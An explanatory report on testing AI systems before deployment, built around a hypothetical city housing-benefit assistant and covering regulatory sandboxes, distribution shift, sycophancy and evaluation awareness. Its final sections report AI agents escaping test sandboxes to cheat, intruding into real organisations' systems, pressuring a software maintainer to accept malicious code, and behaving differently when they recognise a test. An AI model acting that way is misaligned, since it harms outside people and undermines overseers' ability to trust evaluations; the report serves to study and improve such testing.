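One of the first four was Norway's welfare administration, NAV, which is in much the same position as our city. It wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave so that staff could avoid calling them to unnecessary meetings. The sandbox concluded that NAV could lawfully use such a prediction to support its staff, but that it needed a clearer legal basis for training the model on the records of large numbers of people who had already recovered. A test of the model's accuracy could not have revealed this problem. The city should check whether it has a clear legal basis for training a model on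 its old housing-benefit applications.

In another project, the Norwegian company Secure Practice was developing a tool that profiles employees to give each of them suitable computer security training. Workers might reasonably fear that their employer would use the profiles against them. The company and the authority discussed the tool with employees and chose a design that shows the employer results for groups but not for individuals. This is among the clearest published examples of a sandbox changing how a product affects people.

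Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox for medical products called the AI Airlock, and announced the first five technologies in it in December 2024. Some used language models, so the regulator wanted to know how a manufacturer could detect and limit invented statements in a medical text. Others raised the question of how to explain a prediction to a doctor, or how a hospital could notice that a system was getting worse after installation. The Airlock is meant to produce evidence that could settle such questions, and products that take part still need the usual approval. Its results are more useful to people who write rules for medical AI than to a hospital choosing between two products.

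Singapore's sandbox focuses on testing and does not relax any legal requirements for firms. In a 2025 pilot, the government's media and technology agency and the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers then made the sandbox permanent. They reported that the right tests depend heavily on where a system is used, that suitable test data rarely exists at the start, and that it helps to examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answer. They also advised caution in using one language model to grade another. Testers elsewhere can apply these lessons, but they are more about how to test than about the effects of the tested products.

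The US state of Utah goes furthest in relaxing rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can sign agreements that reduce a company's legal exposure while it tests a product. An early agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office studied mental health chatbots at the same time, and the sandbox helped to produce a 2025 state law that requires all such chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data.

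Under another agreement, announced in January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's decision. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. If they find no serious errors in those 250, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 1.2 per cent by the rule of three. That may be good enough for a skin cream, but it is weak assurance for a drug that needs an exact dose. In 2025, Texas became the second state to authorise an AI sandbox.

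These programmes have produced legal clarifications, better testing advice and some design changes. They are also small, with only 21 products across Spain's twelve systems, Norway's first four and the Airlock's first five.

### Voluntary entry and the choice of authority

Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, so they may keep the most worrying products out. A company that suspects its assistant treats some tenants unfairly has little reason to show it to a regulator. The companies that apply are likely to be the more careful ones, or those with the most to gain from publicity.

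This seriously limits what sandboxes can do for public safety, but it isn't a reason to close them. The Act's other requirements still apply to a company that stays outside. As a public buyer, the city can also give companies a commercial reason to take part by awarding extra credit to bidders who share a sandbox report. It should not make a report compulsory, though, because places are scarce and a good small company might have been turned away.

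Marcelin warns that countries may give their authorities very different resources, and that companies could choose the less strict sandboxes. Common EU rules are usually expected to make the sandboxes more alike, but they also require every country to recognise participation in any other country's sandbox and give it the same legal effect. This is convenient for companies, but it makes the problem worse if standards differ, because a generous report from one country counts as much as a strict one from another.

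Common templates would help only with the form of the reports. A better safeguard would be for authorities to examine some of each other's projects. The annual reports could also reveal patterns, such as a country that never suspends a test or never records an incident.

### Regulators as promoters

A sandbox gives the regulator two jobs that can conflict. Ahern describes this tension in finance, where regulators are supposed to control risk while helping new firms compete. The AI Act contains the same tension, since the aims of its sandboxes include faster market access and authorities are to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI".

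After six months of helping a company, officials may want it to succeed, and they may hesitate to find fault later with a design they recommended. The Act leaves the authority's powers intact, so officials can still stop a test, but they may be reluctant to do so when the authority selected the project and perhaps announced it in a press release.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights could provide an outside check. The EDPS suggested that sandbox authorities consult them, since an authority may have to decide whether a risk to those rights justifies suspension. For the housing-benefit assistant, an equality body could look at the delays for people with several employers, and its staff would have no stake in whether the company reached the market on time.

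Ahern notes that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the few firms inside, while a legal advice service can help far more. That seems right for simple questions, but a sandbox is worth the staff time when the answer depends on watching the system work, or when one answer will help many others, as with NAV's old records. The EU can reduce the burden on national authorities by using facilities it has already paid for. The Future of Life Institute lists four large testing projects, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million in combined funding over five years.

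### What the public gets to read

Under Article 57, the public can read the full exit report only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some would not enter a sandbox if their rivals could read about every fault. But the people most affected by a product also need to know about its faults. Companies will probably agree to publish good reports and refuse to publish bad ones, so the published reports will tend to make sandboxes and their products look better than they are.

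The draft regulation would partly remedy this by allowing the authority to publish key findings that are not confidential, and by treating information as open unless the company had marked it as confidential in the plan. The EDPS asked how this fits with the need for the company's consent. Authorities must also publish annual reports, or at least abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons learned. A tenant could learn from such a report that a benefits system had caused an incident, but perhaps not which system.

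Norway's published reports show that a regulator can discuss named products openly and still attract companies. But its sandbox deals mostly with legal questions, and a company may find it easier to publish a discussion of data protection law than a table of its product's errors. The city can make publication of the exit report a condition of the contract without waiting for the law to settle the issue.

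### The effects nobody has measured

Ahern refers to a "dearth of empirical research" on whether regulatory sandboxes work. Existing studies mostly measure money raised, time saved or how many firms survive. No evaluation has yet compared the harm done by AI products that went through a sandbox with the harm done by similar products that did not.

The draft EU rules may not fill this gap. They allow authorities to follow up with companies after the companies leave the sandbox, on a voluntary basis, to see whether participation was effective, to learn how to increase the use of AI, and to write the annual report. An authority could consider harm to the public when judging effectiveness, but the rules do not require it to ask the people on whom the system was used.

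Sandboxes could be evaluated much better if the authority chose among suitable applicants by lottery when there were more of them than places. The companies that won a place and those that lost would then be similar on average, and researchers could compare what happened after their products were released. For benefits systems, they could count needless delays, successful appeals and evictions. They would also have to count products that were never released, because one benefit of a sandbox may be that companies abandon bad ideas.

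One country with a dozen projects could not learn much this way, because serious harms are rare and the products differ too much. Researchers would need to pool results from many countries, which would have to record the same outcomes using the same methods. The joint guidance that governments called for in December 2026 could require countries to do this. It would be best to settle the list of outcomes before most national sandboxes open in 2027, since nobody can run the lottery or collect the first year's figures afterwards.

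## When real use differs from the test

For several years, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a tool much like the housing-benefit assistant, though it doesn't use machine learning. The tool weighs a claimant's age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy, and marks some housing-benefit claims as high risk. Council staff then ask those claimants for evidence. The department adopted the tool because of a successful pilot, in which 64 per cent of the marked claims turned out to be wrong.

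In everyday use, the share was 37 per cent in 2020–21, 34 per cent in 2021–22 and 37 per cent in 2022–23, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). More than 200,000 people with correct claims had to go through a review.

If the assistant's hit rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 60 per cent to about 35 per cent, so 2,000 checks would find 700 errors and needlessly delay 1,300 households. Caseworkers choosing by hand needlessly delay only 1,100. The city would have bought the assistant because it looked much better than caseworkers in the test, but it would do worse than them in real use.

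The published figures don't show why the British tool fell so far short of its pilot. The claims may have changed, or staff may have reviewed them differently after the pilot. To avoid the same shortfall, a buyer needs to know which differences matter, because each requires a different kind of test.

### Different cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it handles in use. A well-known medical example is a model that Epic Systems released in 2018 to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

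Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published an AUROC of 0.63 in 2021. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12 per cent of those alerts were right.

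Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed this to Epic's definition of sepsis rather than to unusual patients. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating, but those predictions don't help anyone. The problem was therefore largely a disagreement about what the model should predict, although it looks like distribution shift. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

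The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, is a clearer example because researchers measured it in the same way at four health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits. Each site had first adjusted the model to its own past patients.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
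|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan used MetroHealth's alert level of 35, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital, which are harder to predict. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

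MetroHealth and Oregon make an instructive pair. The model sorts patients better at MetroHealth, yet its alerts there are right less often, because sepsis is rarer. The share of correct alerts is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the proportion of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, f is the proportion of other patients who trigger one, and p is the proportion of patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth, s is 0.60, f is 0.04 and p is 0.018, so about a fifth of alerts are right. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon and nothing else changed, about half would be.

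An average over all patients can mislead as well. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at nine hospitals in one American health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. But two-thirds of those patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

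A silent trial at the buyer's own site is the best way to find such differences, but it can require a lot of data and time. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, then ran it for five and a half months. A large hospital group can manage that, but a small city would probably need to share the work with others. A trial also covers only the months in which it runs. If a delivery company opens a depot in the city next spring, many more applicants will have several employers, and a trial held this year could not include them.

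### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam took more care than most cities in developing a model to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation. The Dutch government's algorithm register lists the model as Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and arranged for the city to run further tests on the model's results.

The city had trained the model on past investigations, so more than half of the training cases deserved a closer look. In ordinary work, staff picked out only about 7 per cent of people. By the formula for sepsis alerts, this difference affects how many of the model's flags are right. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and 20 per cent of the others (both rates are invented). If half of all applications deserve investigation, 80 per cent of the flags are right, but if only 7 per cent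 do, the share of correct flags falls to 23 per cent.

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The engineers reweighted the training cases to correct this, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

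During a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The city also carried out more investigations, but each was hardly more likely to uncover a problem than before. The city shelved the project in November.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to an alert threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have changed. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications may be too few to rule out chance, but in that case the city couldn't have relied on a favourable result either. The pilot revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed, but people had to hand over bank statements for no reason. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised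 the project before the pilot began.

### Different working conditions

Nurses in Thailand had a different problem with Google's eye-screening system, which was accurate but often gave them no result. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to review the pictures. The AI could give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

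Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The designers had set the system to refuse unclear pictures, and it rejected more than a fifth of those the nurses took. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse believed their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections made the queues longer, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. The rejection rate in Thailand varied from 8 to 39 per cent, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

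An earlier test on Thai patients could not have revealed the problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 "gradable" images, which excludes unclear ones. The Epic figures have a similar gap. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases don't count towards the model's accuracy, because those patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the score at that stage. Readers of an accuracy figure therefore need to know how many cases the testers left out and what happened to those people.

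The remedy in Thailand was largely procedural. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the unclear images alongside patients' records, so that people travelled only if they needed to. The AI itself performed well. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked its work.

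This is probably the easiest kind of gap to find. A few days of testing in several clinics, with each clinic's own camera and lighting, would have been enough to measure the rejection rate. The city could spend a day at its own counter, photographing payslips as tenants bring them in.

### Different users

Testers usually decide in advance what the user will tell the system, but real users leave things out and repeat what their relatives have told them.

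OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test conducted when millions of people were already using the system. The researchers presented it with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 per cent of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For instance, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when they should have gone straight to the emergency department.

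The researchers also had family or friends in the story play down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a different recommendation nearly 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 37, but even the low end would be a concern because worried people do ask their families first.

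*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responded that the failures depend partly on the format of the test. This is a fair objection to the 52 per cent figure, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. If the format changes the answers that much, a good result on neatly written cases would be equally hard to trust, and a model may recognise such cases as a test. Neither paper involved real patients, so neither can show how often the product's users receive bad advice.

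Simulated users can't establish how a system will perform in real use, because they tend to make its job too easy. Zhou and colleagues also asked people and simulators to rate the same qualities of an AI agent's service, and the simulators' ratings were uniformly more positive. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators were an especially poor substitute for speakers of Indian English.

A better test would give the same problem to people with the product, to people without it, and to the product alone. If the product does well alone but people do no better with it than without it, the weakness is in how they and the product communicate, and a more knowledgeable model may not help. A company that expects millions of users could afford to recruit several hundred people, as Zhou and colleagues did, though volunteers pretending to have chest pain would still be calmer than real patients.

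### Different measures of success

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, did well in most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 but began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

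Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it. The company then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version (an A/B test). The automated results were generally good and the users liked the update. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were favourable. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

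Adding more users to the A/B test would probably not have helped. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

Reviewers could easily have tested for sycophancy by writing a few hundred conversations in which someone proposes an unwise plan, then counting how often the model praised the plan. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and would in future block a launch over such behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good. That policy will sometimes delay a good update because an expert has a vague concern about it. The delays seem worth accepting because the new tests will detect only sycophancy, and an expert's unease may be the only warning of the next unwelcome trait.

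In Amsterdam, the same results could suggest bias against different groups, depending on the measure. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, the city's first model flagged 44 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40 per cent of the Dutch and 33 per cent of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Both calculations are correct, but when the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The city chose a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

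The British housing-benefit tool also looks better when judged by savings. In 2021–22, each pound spent on full reviews of suspect claims saved £2.71. A finance department could reasonably call that a success, but a claimant whose form was correct would experience only the review. Testing can't show which view should prevail, so the people who choose the measure need to include someone who represents claimants.

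### People who adapt

OpenAI also learned from the episode that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery that is irritating in a coding assistant can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication. Testers could have imagined that use in advance, but they couldn't have observed how common it would become, because people first had to get used to the product.

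In the city, tenants and their advisers would soon notice that applications with two or three payslips tend to be delayed by three weeks. They would notice sooner if the city showed people the reason for each check, as fairness requires. Some tenants might then leave out their smallest job. The assistant might miss this error because it was rare in the old applications, while honest applicants with three payslips would still have to wait.

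The city can ask experienced benefits advisers beforehand how they expect tenants to react. This costs almost nothing, and the advisers would probably mention the missing payslip. But they can't say how many tenants will leave one out, and a three-month pilot won't show this either if word takes a year to spread.

### Decisions that become data

A system's output can also alter the records that people later use to judge it. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order antibiotics and blood cultures sooner, and the definition that Wong and colleagues used counts those orders as evidence of infection, so an alert can help make itself look correct. Sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals installed the new version, which is some reassurance, and clinicians had already been receiving alerts from the old one. A silent comparison of the two versions would have been more convincing, but the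 hospitals couldn't hide the alerts because they depended on them for patient care, which is why a silent trial is best done before anyone relies on the system.

The same thing could happen to the city's applicants who have several employers. Suppose that in the assistant's first year, caseworkers check 400 of these 1,000 people and find 200 errors. They also check 1,600 of the other 19,000 applicants and find 1,000 errors. (These numbers are invented.) The company then retrains the assistant on the year's records and treats every unchecked application as correct.

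Those records show errors for 20 per cent of the people with several employers and about 5 per cent of everyone else, so people with several employers look nearly four times as error-prone. But the caseworkers checked 40 per cent of them and only 8 per cent of the others. They found an error in half of the applications they checked from people with several employers and in 63 per cent of the others they checked. These results give no reason to check this group more often, yet the retrained assistant is likely to add checks. Caseworkers will then find more errors in the group because they are checking it more often, and the next version will learn from those errors.

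Neither a silent trial nor a short pilot would show this, because the company wouldn't retrain the assistant until afterwards. Engineers can simulate the process instead. They train a version on old applications, let it choose which ones to check, hide the results for the rest, retrain it and repeat. This takes little computing power, but it requires the true result for applications nobody thought suspicious, and most offices have never collected it.

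Random checks after the first payment would supply those results, both for the rehearsal and after launch. The silent trial needs these checks too. Having caseworkers check 200 randomly chosen applications a year from those the assistant had let through would take a tenth of the office's capacity. The company could then estimate the real error rate in each group, but it would need to pick extra applications from people with several employers, because a random 200 would include only about seven.

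### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms are caused partly by the number of people using a system, so even a careful small trial can't produce them. A small trial can also miss a rare failure, but only by chance.

Around the time of the GPT-4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all of them. Friends may disagree with one another's bad advice, but if they all ask the same model, they may all hear the same bad advice and take it for agreement.

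In a benefit office, one caseworker may distrust handwritten payslips, but a tenant assigned to that caseworker this year will probably get a different one next year. If an AI assistant that makes the same mistake reads every application, the tenant faces it every time she applies, and would face it in any other city that had bought the product.

Marta, the letting agent in the invented story, refused the hospital porter after three tenants with several jobs had paid their first rent late. In a trial with 600 volunteers, only about 30 would have several employers. Even if some of them paid late, they would be spread across the city, and hardly any agent would meet more than one. In full use, the office would check 400 such people a year, enough for many agents to notice a pattern. Writing the story took little effort and revealed the danger, but the city can't measure how many agents would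 behave like Marta until late payments are common enough for agents to notice.

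## When AI systems recognise or leave the test environment

The gaps described so far can affect quite simple software, and capable language models add two more. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, and if it works as an agent, its actions may reach people outside the test.

Recognising or leaving the test environment is not a worry for the housing-benefit assistant while it only turns application forms into scores. But suppose the company adds an agent that emails employers to confirm what tenants earn. (The agent and the numbers about it are invented.) A tenant called "Test Tenant", or a payslip with last year's date, could reveal to the agent that nobody is waiting for the money. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is probably testing it.

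### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise tests is to show it records of tests and of real use and ask which are which. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also looks at whether models tend to make this distinction without being asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both the ability and the unprompted tendency in four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The two can differ a lot, because asking the question suggests that the case might be a test.

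Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In one UK AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes both results. The Claude result also matters to ordinary users because Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

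Testers can't judge how well Mythos 5.2 recognises tests from the 96 per cent rate alone. They also need to know how often it raises the same question in real work. If that rate were 90 per cent, the model could hardly tell tests from real work.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's summary for the earlier Mythos 5, reproduced in *claude fable 5*, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words. Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning therefore gives only a minimum estimate of its awareness. The method may also be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

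For this reason, Anthropic also examines activity inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes how this worked for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools, which turn some of the model's internal activity into readable form, reviews each record from an automated audit. A judge then scores the record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

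The 43 per cent and 96 per cent figures are not comparable, because UK AISI counted runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test, while Anthropic counted records in which that possibility appeared to affect what the model did.

### Whether the model behaves differently

Recognising a test doesn't invalidate the result if the model would have behaved the same way without recognising it. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Its published principles allow Claude to say that it suspects a test, but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real.

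If an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a test that finds no failures can lose most of its value as evidence. Suppose the company runs its email agent through 3,000 sessions and sees no improper email. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. But if the agent recognised the test in 96 per cent of the sessions and behaved well for that reason, only the other 120 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 40. This is the worst case, because if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 3,000 sessions count.

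To find out which case applies, testers can run the same task in a plainly artificial version and a realistic one. The two versions should differ only in the clues that the task is a test. If the realistic one also has longer emails and angrier employers, failures could rise because the task is harder.

There is some evidence that AI systems change their behaviour when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports, though reacting to a monitor isn't quite the same as recognising a test. A digest of research from 2025, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, reports more direct evidence from deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules. The method greatly reduced scheming in tests, but part of the improvement came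 from the models recognising the tests.

cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the 43 per cent could include both a model that merely points out an artificial detail and one that drops a harmful plan, and the second would worry an assessor much more.

In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two earlier Claude models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But UK AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

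### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In August it found a fourth case, which dated from the previous January. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481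 million records, which found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, so this finding depends partly on how well one Claude model can spot another's misconduct.

UK AISI had its own incident that month, though no agent had escaped, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs after its security team noticed unexpected traffic, and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the code was not added to the project.

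UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that the incident caused no real-world harm. That seems right if harm means damaged systems or stolen data. But the maintainer still had to deal with a campaign that nobody had warned them about, and that would count in an impact assessment.

In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported further cases in October, some of them on US government websites. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified the agencies. It had already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty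 after the incidents.

### When a model takes real people for simulated ones

The UK incident also shows that suspecting a test can make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

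Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss such an attack on the grounds that the model believed nobody would get hurt. The July incident supports this advice, since the people were real. If the city's email agent mistook a real tenant for a test case, it might send her employer something about her that it would never send if it recognised that she was real.

Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters because only better training would protect people outside a test.

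### The EU's response and the research exemption

The European Commission gained new powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, days after the first disclosures. It can evaluate models before release, restrict their market access, and fine a provider €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

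The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office's first round of requests to model providers covers outside testing, monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal cases against the two companies could open that month or in January.

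It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incident in which an agent entered Hugging Face during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's rules on such testing describe planned trials, and this incident was not planned.

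The Commission takes the opposite view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes its statement that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models left a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. So the Commission evidently thinks that at least the duty to report applies to tests.

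Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is hard to apply to an unreleased model. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. A court might still prefer the narrower reading.

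Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers are poorly suited to the problem. It can take a model off the market, but a company can keep testing in its own laboratory or replace the model with another. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify what safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

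### Assessing the impact of the test itself

These tests affected people who had not agreed to take part and did not know about them. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of UK AISI's test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI and Anthropic both ran their tests without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal when testers want to know the most a model can do. Outsiders were therefore exposed to a more dangerous system than ordinary customers would be.

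A risky test should therefore have its own impact assessment. The company would probably test its email agent on copied applications, which contain the addresses of real employers. If a mistake connects the agent to a working email account, an employer could receive a message implying that the council is investigating one of its staff. The assessor should list tenants and employers as affected, though neither takes part in the test. The company can then replace every address with one it controls, which protects people even if the test's isolation fails. The company should also name someone to watch the test and stop it if necessary, and someone to tell the people affected if anything gets out.

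UK AISI did part of this after its incident. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and by the time it resumed most testing around the start of October, it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Design matters because a badly made task can provoke the behaviour. In another UK AISI test, a mistake made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to get at the institute's own systems. UK AISI reports no damage or leak.

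### Making tests harder to recognise

Safety and realism can conflict in a test environment. An address like employer@example.com protects real employers but may also let the agent recognise that it is in a test. The company could register ordinary-looking addresses of its own at little cost, but building a convincing copy of the whole internet is much harder.

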